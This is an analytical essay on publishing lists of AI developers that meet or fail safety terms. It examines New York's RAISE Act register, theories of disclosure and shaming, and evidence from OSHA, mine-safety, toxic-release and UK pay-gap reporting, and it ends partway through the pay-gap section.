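# Publishing the Names of AI Developers That Meet or Fail Safety Terms

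## What a public compliance list is

A public compliance list is a record, open to anyone, of which companies meet a stated requirement and which do not. In AI safety, the companies are developers, meaning firms that train large AI models. The requirements are safety terms, which are duties worded so that an outsider can judge whether a developer has met them. A safety body judges compliance, and may be a regulator, a government institute, a standards organisation or a private rater. Some lists give a verdict on every firm, while others, including one that New York State is about to publish, record little more than which firms have submitted a form.

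### New York's register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will require a state office to "maintain and publish a list" of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

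The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A developer's disclosure statement gives its identity, every name it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who holds five per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of fifty per cent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The office may ask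 for more, but none of the items listed in the statute concern how a developer tests its models or how those models behave. Large developers also pay proportionate shares of the costs of supervision. These provisions look administrative, since they help the office contact developers and bill them.

That office is DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

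A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the costs of supervision. DIGIT may impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing, and the same daily rate applies to a developer that leaves false information uncorrected. Failing to file for a full year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest firm that counts as large. Section 1428 also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but it contains no power to shut a developer down. Its penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define, and a developer's lawyers may well notice that. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to give details when reporters asked how the state would act against firms that do not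 register.

The state has apparently not published any names yet. The Paypers and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but neither outlet reports that either company has done so. EconoTimes named no registrant on 18 November, nor did National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from later that month. The duty to publish does not begin until 1 January, and section 1428 sets no date for the first list, no format and no timetable for updating it.

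### What a reader can learn from it

A developer's presence on New York's list will show little more than that it filed a statement. It will not show that the statement is true, that the developer's safety practices are good, or that the developer has paid its share of the costs, which is a separate duty. A developer could be on the list while the state is suing it for ignoring its own safety policy, and section 1428 has no procedure for removing a developer. It is also unclear whether the list includes developers whose statements have expired, because it covers those that "have filed", and a developer with a lapsed statement has still filed one.

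A missing name is harder to interpret, because a bare list doesn't show why the name is missing. The developer may be breaking the law. But it may also have trained nothing above the computing threshold or earned too little, or it may have no model that anyone develops, deploys or operates in New York. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2026 becomes large on the day the Act takes effect.

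The office may also struggle, at least at first, because developers do not have to publish how much computing power they used. Each developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether it is covered. National Law Review advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, New York connections and any exceptions. A developer may be missing from the register because of an internal memo that no outsider has read.

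A fairly simple fix is for a safety body to publish the names of all the developers it believes the law covers and mark whether each has filed. Readers can then see which of those developers have not filed. The drawback is that officials must decide who is covered, tell those firms, and defend the decision when a firm disagrees. Section 1428 does not require DIGIT to do that work when compiling the list, so the list will be less informative.

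### Four kinds of list

New York's list is a register, which names the developers that have filed what a law requires. A signatory list names those that have made a promise, such as the European Commission's list of companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a graded ranking, such as the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a safety body grades developers on its judgement of their conduct. A notice of violation names a particular developer for a particular breach. The New York attorney general would in effect issue one by suing a large frontier developer for departing from its own safety policy. A collection of such notices is a list of offenders.

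Registers and signatory lists are easy to compile and hard to dispute because the publisher only needs to know that a form or signature arrived, so they contain almost no information about how developers behave. Rankings and notices of violation do provide that information, but they require someone to gather evidence and make a judgement that the developer will often contest.

The kinds of list also differ in what a missing name means. On a signatory list, it usually means that the company chose not to sign, which is informative if the reader knows the company had the chance. On a list of violation notices, it may mean that the developer behaved well or that no one looked. A ranking is less ambiguous because the publisher picks the developers and grades each one, though readers still learn nothing about firms outside the sample.

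A publisher could combine a register of filings with a list of violations by adding a column to the register for notices of violation. Readers could then see if a developer had filed its papers and broken its commitments in the same year.

### Names, documents and confidential reports

People often use "transparency" for three different arrangements. In the first, a safety body publishes names, which is a statement about those developers. In the second, a law requires developers to publish documents about themselves, which readers must judge on their own. In the third, developers report to officials in confidence, and the public doesn't see the reports. The RAISE Act contains all three, and most of its safety content is outside the register.

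| What the developer produces | Who must produce it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, every two years or on a material change | DIGIT; the public sees at least the developer's name |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers, with a yearly review | Anyone, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Anyone, on the developer's website |
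| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | DIGIT and other government bodies it chooses |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers, normally every quarter | DIGIT and other government bodies it chooses |

The frontier AI framework is the developer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, a term the Act reserves for very large harms. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Act also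 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

All this gives an outside reader plenty of material but no finding on whether developers comply. The reader has to compare a developer's framework with the statute to see whether it meets the Act, and needs evidence from inside the company to know whether the developer follows it. The Act does not even require developers to send their frameworks to DIGIT. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lists that step among the extra requirements that the office may consider adding by rule, along with the publication of information after an incident.

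The public will not see the reports most likely to embarrass a developer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) exempts reports of critical safety incidents (events such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone) from the state's public-records law, along with risk assessments for models that a company uses internally. From 2028, DIGIT will produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. A developer with five serious incidents would therefore look the same on the register as a developer with none. There are so few firms of this size that anonymising the report may not hide which ones had incidents. Readers will guess, which is arguably worse for an innocent developer than a plain statement would be.

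Confidentiality still has a purpose. A developer that expects every report to become public has a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly, and some reports will describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. Proposals to share the reports more widely have tended to keep them confidential. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation. More governments would then learn of incidents without any more information reaching the public.

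### Who can act as a safety body

Only some publishers of these lists, such as regulators, can force a developer to answer. In New York, two offices share this work. DIGIT collects filings and fines developers that don't file. The attorney general sues over more serious failures, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) caps the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident, or violates its own framework. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit for these cases on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes reports that she was still hiring for it.

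Government institutes tend to have expertise but no power to penalize developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models that developers agree to give it access to. New York has set up a similar body, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and, according to The Paypers, work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. If those reviews were published with the companies' names, they would be much closer to a verdict on each company than New York's register is.

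A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes requirements and normally leaves other organisations to certify that a company meets them. Its power comes from its wording, because once several publishers adopt the same term, a developer cannot pass on one list and fail on another merely because the definitions differ. Private raters have the least power but the most freedom, since they can start without a statute and grade conduct that no law covers. Developers can ignore their questions, so private raters will more often have to enter "not shown", which means the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail.

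### The decisions a publisher must take

The publisher first decides what the list is for, because a list that gives a regulator its contacts needs different contents from one that guides customers or puts pressure on laggards. New York's disclosure statement suits the regulator. Based on that purpose, the publisher decides which developers the list must account for, including those that stay silent, and then writes the terms. "Has filed a statement" is easy to check, but competent assessors could disagree at length about whether a developer "complies with its own framework", so the publisher has to define a breach before it names anyone for one.

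After setting the terms, the publisher chooses what evidence it will accept and who will check it. It makes sense to choose the form of the list (bare names, passes and fails, or grades) only after that. Next, the publisher decides how a developer will hear of a verdict before the public does, how the developer can object, and how fast mistakes will be corrected. Section 1428 grants a hearing before a fine but none before publication. The lack of a hearing before publication would matter far more for a list of violators than it does for a list of filers.

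Evaluation is logically the last decision, but the publisher has to prepare for it before the list appears, because measuring a change in developers' conduct requires a record of what they did beforehand. DIGIT's annual report must include any changes to the Act that the office recommends, but the Act does not require the office to find out whether the register has changed anything.

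## What naming developers can achieve and who has to act on it

A published compliance list hurts a developer only when readers act on it, for example when a customer cancels a contract, an engineer turns down a job or a regulator opens a case. The list's designer therefore has to know who will read it, what those readers could do to a developer and whether they have any reason to do it.

### The disclosure cycle

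In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen policies that legally require organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as restaurant hygiene grades and inventories of toxic emissions. They call the steps between publication and lower risk an "action cycle". People who use the information change their opinion of the organisation and then their behaviour, for instance by buying from someone else. The organisation notices, works out why, and alters its products or practices.

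The cycle can fail at any of these steps. A hospital choosing an AI model may never see the list, or may not understand the safety terms. It may understand them but stay with its supplier because switching would cost too much. Or it may switch, and the developer may attribute the loss to its prices. Buyers can easily prevent this last failure by naming the failed safety term in the letter that rejects the bid.

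Fung and colleagues also distinguish a policy that changes behaviour from one that achieves its aim. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. A compliance list could fail in the same way. If it records only whether a developer has published a safety framework, developers may write longer frameworks without changing how they test their models.

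According to the book, people use new information when it has value to them, fits how they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. Its value depends partly on whether they have a choice. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, and American rules on labelling hazardous chemicals at work had little impact partly because workers found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use different chemicals. Whether information fits people's decisions depends mostly on when and where they see it. Diners in Los Angeles are more likely to use the hygiene grade than an online database with similar information because the grade is in the restaurant's window. Information can also be hard to understand, and one study found that workers understood only about 60% of what was in the safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals.

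The lack of choice may be the hardest of these problems for AI. Few companies train the largest models, and if all of them fail a term, a buyer who needs such a model can't punish any of them by switching.

### Who could act on a list

**Business buyers and public procurement.** A company buying access to a model cares most about harm to itself, such as leaked data or a lawsuit from its customers. It needs a recent verdict on the model it is about to buy, included in the supplier checks its purchasing staff already carry out. A verdict on the developer as a whole is less useful, and an entry showing only that the developer filed a form is no use.

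A government can go further and write a purchasing rule, for example that no department may buy from a developer that fails a particular term. Thousands of officials would then act on the list without forming a view about AI safety. The rule needs pass or fail results clear enough to survive a challenge from a losing bidder. It also needs to specify how officials should treat a result of "not shown". If they treat it as a pass, developers have a reason to withhold evidence. If they treat it as a fail, a small developer that nobody has assessed loses the contract through no fault of its own. Officials could avoid both problems by letting an unassessed developer submit its evidence before bidding closes.

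**Investors and insurers.** Investors want to know what a breach will cost. New York's top penalty, $3 million, is under 0.6% of any large developer's yearly revenue, so the fine will hardly worry them. They would care more about what the breach reveals. To tell a late form from a missing safeguard, they need the breach's date, its seriousness and the developer's record. Some investors have other motives. Yadin (2019), in *Regulatory Shaming*, notes that many refuse to hold companies whose conduct they object to, such as tobacco and arms companies, and that some fear being shamed themselves.

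Insurers need more detail than any other reader, because they have to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. They would want incident records for each developer, with definitions that stay the same for years. New York's anonymised totals will be almost useless to them. With better data, an insurer could charge a careless developer more, refuse to cover it, or make a particular safeguard a condition of the policy.

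**Staff and recruits.** A researcher whom several developers want to hire can leave much more easily than the workers in the chemical example could. Recruits need a list most because they can't see inside the company yet. Existing staff already know a good deal, so an overall grade adds little for them. A precise entry, such as one recording that the developer promised outside testing before release and skipped it for a named model, lets them compare the public record with what they saw at work. Employees can also act together. Van Erp's *Shaming and Compliance* reports a study of American workplaces in which publicity about one firm's safety violations improved conduct at neighbouring firms where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. However, the people who resign over a failed safety term may be the ones most likely to have fixed it.

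**Other regulators and courts.** A name alone gives other regulators little more than a lead. To open their own case, they need the exact wording of the term, the evidence behind the verdict and the date of the conduct. The term also has to mean the same thing in their own law, or a regulator elsewhere will learn very little from a finding in New York. A court would examine the evidence afresh, but a published finding could help a plaintiff argue that the developer knew about a weakness and didn't fix it. In a post about companies that obstruct climate policy, Yadin includes plaintiffs and creditors among the people who may act when a regulator shames a firm.

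**Rival developers.** A rival that passes can advertise the fact, provided the publisher judges every developer on the same term at about the same time. Yadin expects some firms to go to great lengths to distance themselves from a shamed competitor. Rivals also learn what is normal from a list. If four out of five developers let outsiders test their models, the fifth will struggle to argue that outside testing is impractical. But if only one does, the other four may be reassured that they are not unusual. A publisher who expects poor results on a term should consider this risk before publishing them.

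### Why silence should count against a developer

All of these readers depend on evidence that developers often hold and may prefer to keep private. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that buyers can get sellers to disclose such evidence by being suspicious of silence, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose five developers have safety quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers pay each developer an amount equal to the quality they expect, and they can check any quality that a developer discloses. At first nobody discloses, so buyers can't tell the developers apart and pay each one the average, 3. Developer 5 can get 5 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers now know that the silent developers are 1 to 4, and pay them 2.5 each. That gives developer 4 a reason to disclose, and then developers 3 and 2 in turn for the same reason.

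| Developers still silent | Price buyers pay each of them | Price the best of them gets by disclosing | Its gain, before any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If disclosure is free, a developer will disclose for any gain, so every developer except the worst, developer 1, discloses. Buyers then know that a silent developer is developer 1 and pay it 1, the same as it would have got by disclosing.

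Now suppose disclosure costs 1. Developers 5 and 4 still disclose, because they gain 2 and 1.5. Developer 3 would gain only 1, which the cost wipes out, so it stays silent along with 1 and 2. Buyers pay all three of them 2, which is too little for developer 3 and too much for developer 1. (Developer 3 is on a knife edge here. If buyers expected it to disclose, they would pay a silent developer only 1.5, and disclosing would be worth the cost after all.)

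Buyers can reason this way only if they notice that a developer has stayed silent. A buyer who doesn't know the developers were asked about safety will probably treat a silent one as average and pay it 3. At that price, developers 1 and 2 do better by staying silent, even if disclosure is free, and developer 3 gains nothing by disclosing. An entry reading "did not disclose" shows that the developer was asked and didn't answer, while developers 4 and 5 did, so the buyer can work out that the silent three average 2. Once the price falls to 2, developer 3 has a reason to disclose, and if disclosure is free, developer 2 follows.

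A publisher can also lower the cost of disclosure. If every safety body accepted the same standard form, and that cut the cost from 1 to 0.4, developers 3 and 2 would each gain more from disclosing than they spent.

### Where the argument is weak

Unravelling depends on developers knowing their own quality. A restaurant owner knows whether the kitchen is dirty, but a developer may not know how its model would behave in untested conditions. A developer that expects bad results could also avoid running the test. Whoever compiles a list should therefore ask developers what they have tested as well as what they found.

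Buyers must also be able to check what developers disclose, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company. And they must be able to agree on what counts as better. If two developers use "outside testing" to mean different things, a buyer can't rank them even when both are telling the truth.

Good developers also sometimes have legitimate reasons not to answer. A detailed answer may help an attacker, and each precise promise adds some legal risk where the state can sue over broken promises, as in New York. It will be unfair if readers suspect a developer that stays silent for these reasons. The publisher can reduce this unfairness by using "did not disclose" only for questions that the developer could have answered safely, and by confirming that the developer received them.

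People may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

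A professional buyer with a legal department may be harder to fool than a participant in a simple game. But the feedback condition is worrying for AI, because a company that trusts a silent developer could go for years without learning what the developer withheld, whereas a diner who trusts the wrong restaurant may find out that night. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A compliance list could do this by printing, next to each "did not disclose", the number of developers that answered the same question.

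### Customers do not bear most of the harm

The argument so far depends on buyers wanting safety enough to pay for it. They may not want it that much for the risks that matter most here, because a catastrophe would mainly harm people who never bought the product.

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A business customer that would bear $1 million of the damage has an expected loss of $100 a year, so it has no selfish reason to pay more than $100 a year extra for a safer model. Its incentive is even smaller than that, because dropping a dangerous model doesn't protect it the way avoiding a dirty restaurant protects a diner from food poisoning. The customer is still exposed to the disaster for as long as the developer keeps running the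 model for everyone else.

This also prevents the unravelling. If buyers pay only a hundredth of the value of safety, the gains in the table shrink to between 0.005 and 0.02, and a disclosure cost of 1 keeps all five developers silent. Even perfectly suspicious buyers would not change this, because they would correctly infer that some of the silent developers are dangerous and buy from them anyway.

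There is evidence that markets behave like this. Several studies that van Erp reviewed found that share prices fell after accounting fraud but not after environmental offences or human rights violations. Investors punished conduct that hurt shareholders and largely ignored harm to third parties. Yadin cites an average fall of up to 5% in share prices when the press first reports allegations of corporate crime, but her example of such a crime is fraud, so the figure gives little reason to expect a similar fall over AI catastrophes.

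A defender of lists might say that this is no reason to dismiss customers entirely, since some safeguards protect both customers and strangers. Security that stops thieves from stealing a model may also protect the data that customers send to it. But the overlap is partial, and a developer could satisfy every customer while neglecting other risks, such as the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon.

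The better reply is that readers other than customers can act. A regulator has a duty to the public, whoever the customers are. A government that buys AI can write purchasing rules that serve the public's interest, and officials who would otherwise choose on price must follow them. Staff may refuse to do work they think endangers strangers. An insurer that has agreed to pay up to $10 billion after the disaster in the example has an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is 10,000 times the customer's.

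Each of these has limits. That insurer has priced only 1% of the possible damage, and it has a stake only if the developer buys cover and a court would hold the developer liable. Staff own shares in some companies, and governments may want the most capable model more than the safest one. Even so, the reply seems right to me as a matter of design, because a list meant to reduce catastrophic risk should first give regulators, purchasing officials and insurers what they need, even if that makes it dull for ordinary customers.

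### The case for shaming, and its critics

Yadin, a legal scholar, has a theory of how publicity can influence people who are not customers. She defines regulatory shaming as when a government agency deliberately publishes information about a company's misbehaviour to send the public a negative message for a regulatory purpose. For example, a label that gives the grams of trans fat in a biscuit is disclosure, but an agency is shaming manufacturers if it ranks them as good or bad by their use of trans fat and condemns the bad ones. New York's register is disclosure, while a list of developers that broke their own safety promises would come close to shaming, even if officials worded it neutrally.

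Shaming succeeds only if the agency reaches the right audience, the audience agrees that the conduct was wrong, and its members do something that harms the company enough to make it change. Yadin argues that agencies should use shaming because it is cheap, because it lets citizens decide whether a company deserves punishment, and because companies, unlike people, have no feelings to hurt. She adds that it suits new technologies, where regulators often have no formal power to act. *Colouring outside the lines* (Yadin, 2025) describes government blacklists and similar colour-coded lists as a growing practice in many countries.

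The argument from cost is weaker for AI than for many of her examples. A press release is cheap once an inspector has found a missing guard rail, but finding out whether an AI developer followed its own testing procedure could take months. She also suggests that regulators can begin with shaming and move to harsher measures if it fails, but mentions that scholars of this gradual approach consider it unsuitable where the danger may be catastrophic. A developer could ignore the mild sanction and cause the disaster before the regulator reached the severe one.

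Yadin also concedes that an agency can't control how harshly the public reacts. Shaming could bankrupt a company over a modest breach, and it may hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. Large companies attract more attention, but they can absorb more damage and hire better lawyers.

Van Erp is more doubtful about the method. The studies she reviews mostly find that shaming improves compliance, but only among those who care about their reputation and regard the rule as legitimate. She calls it a risky tool because its effects are hard to predict. The press often ignores announcements about smaller offences. Some companies are too obscure for the public to shame, and some industries, including tobacco and weapons, do well despite their bad reputations. Other companies make a show of reform but change very little. If a company does want to reform, shaming may have driven away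 the investors and clients whose money would have paid for it.

Notoriety can even help a company. Van Erp cites research in which misconduct by Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who took it as a sign of boldness. AI developers could benefit similarly, because a finding that a model is dangerously capable is also evidence of how well it works. A publisher can reduce that risk by naming the missing safeguard and leaving the model's capabilities out of the headline.

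Her review also supports condemning the offence without rejecting the offender. A list that did this would state which term a developer failed and what it must do to pass, without calling the developer "unsafe". The publisher should also warn developers before naming them. When Slovenia announced that it would publish the names of businesses with tax debts, those businesses cut their debts by 8.5% before the list appeared, but 96% of the businesses on the first list were still on the second.

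## What happened when companies were named in corporate reporting

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces for hazards, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a large enough fine. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Each release named the employer, described the violations and implied that the employer was putting its workers in danger. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines.

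Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested whether the press releases made other employers safer. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near employers fined just below it. He looked only at fines close to the cutoff because employers with large fines differ from the rest in many ways, and their neighbours may too. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that it is more likely to be in the newspaper. If nothing else changes at the cutoff, any sudden difference between the two groups of neighbours must come from the press releases.

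The method fails if someone can push fines to one side of the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the rule publicly, so employers had no reason to aim for $39,999. Its inspectors also calculated fines by a set procedure. Johnson found no bunching of fines on either side of the cutoff, and when he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared.

Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports that workplaces within 5 km of one fined just above the cutoff, and in the same sector, had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near a workplace fined just below it. To estimate the effect of a press release itself, Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26. This gives about 1.7 fewer violations per release, a 73% reduction from the comparison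 workplaces' average of 2.36. The effect appeared quickly and was still there three years later.

The effect also faded with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives reductions of about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance. Serious accidents fell as well. Near workplaces fined just above the cutoff, OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or a multiple hospitalisation. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is much less certain.

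Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft said "at least 40", counting only workplaces within 5 km, and the higher number seems to come from counting those up to 50 km away. OSHA can't issue a release until an inspector has visited a workplace and found serious violations, so the study gives agencies a good reason to publicise what their inspectors find, but not to employ fewer inspectors.

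Van Erp's review mentions that the improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson (2022) adds that it was larger where local newspapers were robust. He takes this as evidence that employers feared their own workers' reaction to bad publicity. If they had instead feared an inspection, they should have started with the hazards described in the press release, but other violations fell at least as much. This is only suggestive, since an employer expecting an inspector might fix everything. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that unions and local newspapers have both been declining, so the same policy might achieve less now.

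Almost all of this evidence concerns neighbouring workplaces. The named workplaces seem to have improved too, but the data included few of them, and Johnson calls that result suggestive. He also studied only fines near the cutoff, which was higher than 99% of all OSHA fines. His results therefore provide little evidence about naming companies for minor breaches.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

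A disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The clause requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must file a separate notice within four business days.

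The federal mine-safety agency had already been posting all of this information (inspections, violations and injuries) on its website since 2000, usually within a day of each inspection. But few people visited the site, and it listed records by mine, so anyone who wanted a company's overall record had to compile it. The new rule made companies compile these records themselves and present them to investors. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore test whether making public information more prominent matters.

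The 2016 draft of *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* compares mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to other mines, before and after the law. It reports that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines with SEC-registered owners, relative to the others. The injury figure is important because citations could also fall if inspectors became more lenient.

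This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the law. Their paths had matched since 2000, and they had reacted alike to a 2006 mine-safety law that covered both. Public anger about the disaster is therefore less likely to explain the result, although that anger may have been directed more at large, well-known owners.

In coal mines, where output is easy to measure, the safety improvements reduced the amount of coal produced per hour of work. The draft describes this loss in two inconsistent ways. Its summary reports a fall in labour productivity of about 0.9%, while its introduction reports a rise in labour costs equal to 0.9% of revenue. The second would mean a larger fall in productivity, because wages are only part of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* repeats the productivity figure.

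Investors also reacted when a company filed an imminent-danger notice. Its share price fell by an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. According to Chicago Booth, fund ownership fell more than twice as much as when the same kind of order appeared only on the agency's website. These reactions slightly qualify the earlier point that investors largely ignore harm to third parties, although shareholders' own money was also at stake because regulators can close a dangerous mine.

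The study supports an inexpensive compliance list, in which a safety body could gather what developers have already published and set it out under each developer's name, so that buyers don't have to search several websites. But the mining records came from federal inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Putting a developer's unchecked claims on such a list would make them easier to find but not more accurate.

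### Toxic releases that companies estimated themselves

Since 1987, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required manufacturers above a certain size to report how many pounds of each listed chemical each of their plants releases. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001). Researchers have disputed both how much of that fall was real and how much publicity contributed to it.

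Plants could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they could choose among several estimation methods. A plant could also report an activity as recycling one year and later reclassify it as part of the production process, which the inventory doesn't cover. Graham and Miller call these "paper changes" and cite a study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 in which such changes accounted for half of the reductions. Paper changes could also make a company look worse. Some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold when the paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994.

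De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' emissions reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many naturally occurring sets of figures, in which about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately, though the test can't distinguish dishonesty from careless guessing.

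A list built on self-reports can produce false accusations as well as false assurance. The inventory and related data indicated dangerous industrial air pollution in Portland, but a ProPublica reporter who investigated found that this was false.

It is hard to tell what caused the cuts, since nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987 and there is no earlier trend to compare with. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries, which had reported some of the largest cuts. She found that refineries really had become cleaner, but largely because of regulations on other air pollutants. Equipment installed to meet a limit on one pollutant can remove toxic chemicals too. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases.

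Bui also questioned earlier studies that found share prices fell when the inventory came out. Those studies had treated each company as a separate piece of evidence, but every company's figures appear on the same day, so one piece of market news can move all the shares at once. Once she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant. She concluded that publicity most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Her conclusion is consistent with the case for designing an AI list with regulators in mind.

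Graham and Miller describe a similar case in which disclosure helped lead to legislation. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies called his estimate paranoia. The first reports showed 2.7 billion pounds. That figure increased support for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required companies to cut toxic air emissions.

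A few plants could dominate the totals. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the national fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed new equipment under a legal settlement. None of these reasons involves embarrassment at being named. An average across five AI developers will have the same problem, because one merger or cancelled model could look like an industry-wide improvement.

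Publicity made some executives want above all to get their companies off the lists of top polluters before the next edition. This goal favoured quick fixes, such as better cleaning procedures and simple substitutions of one chemical for another, over slower changes to products. Since the inventory measured chemicals by weight, it gave companies no reason to cut the most dangerous ones first. Companies could also improve their figures by switching to a harmful chemical that the inventory didn't cover, though Bui found no sign that refineries had done so. If an AI list ranks developers by the number of terms they meet, developers will probably start with the terms that are easiest to meet.

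### The UK gender pay gap

Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay, along with figures on bonuses and the share of women at each pay level. Employers post the figures on their own websites and on a government website. About 10,500 employers must report each year, and newspapers regularly single out the worst.

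*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) used official pay records from 2013 to 2021 to compare employees in firms just above and just below the 250-employee threshold. Firms could avoid the duty by staying below 250 employees, so the researchers sorted them by their size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the policy. They kept only firms with 200 to 300 employees and measured how much more the pay gap changed in the larger firms than in the smaller ones once reporting began.

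The gap between men's and women's pay narrowed by 19%, from £2.60 an hour to about £2.10. It narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, not because women's pay rose. Men at these firms received smaller increases in bonuses and fewer promotions than men in the comparison firms.

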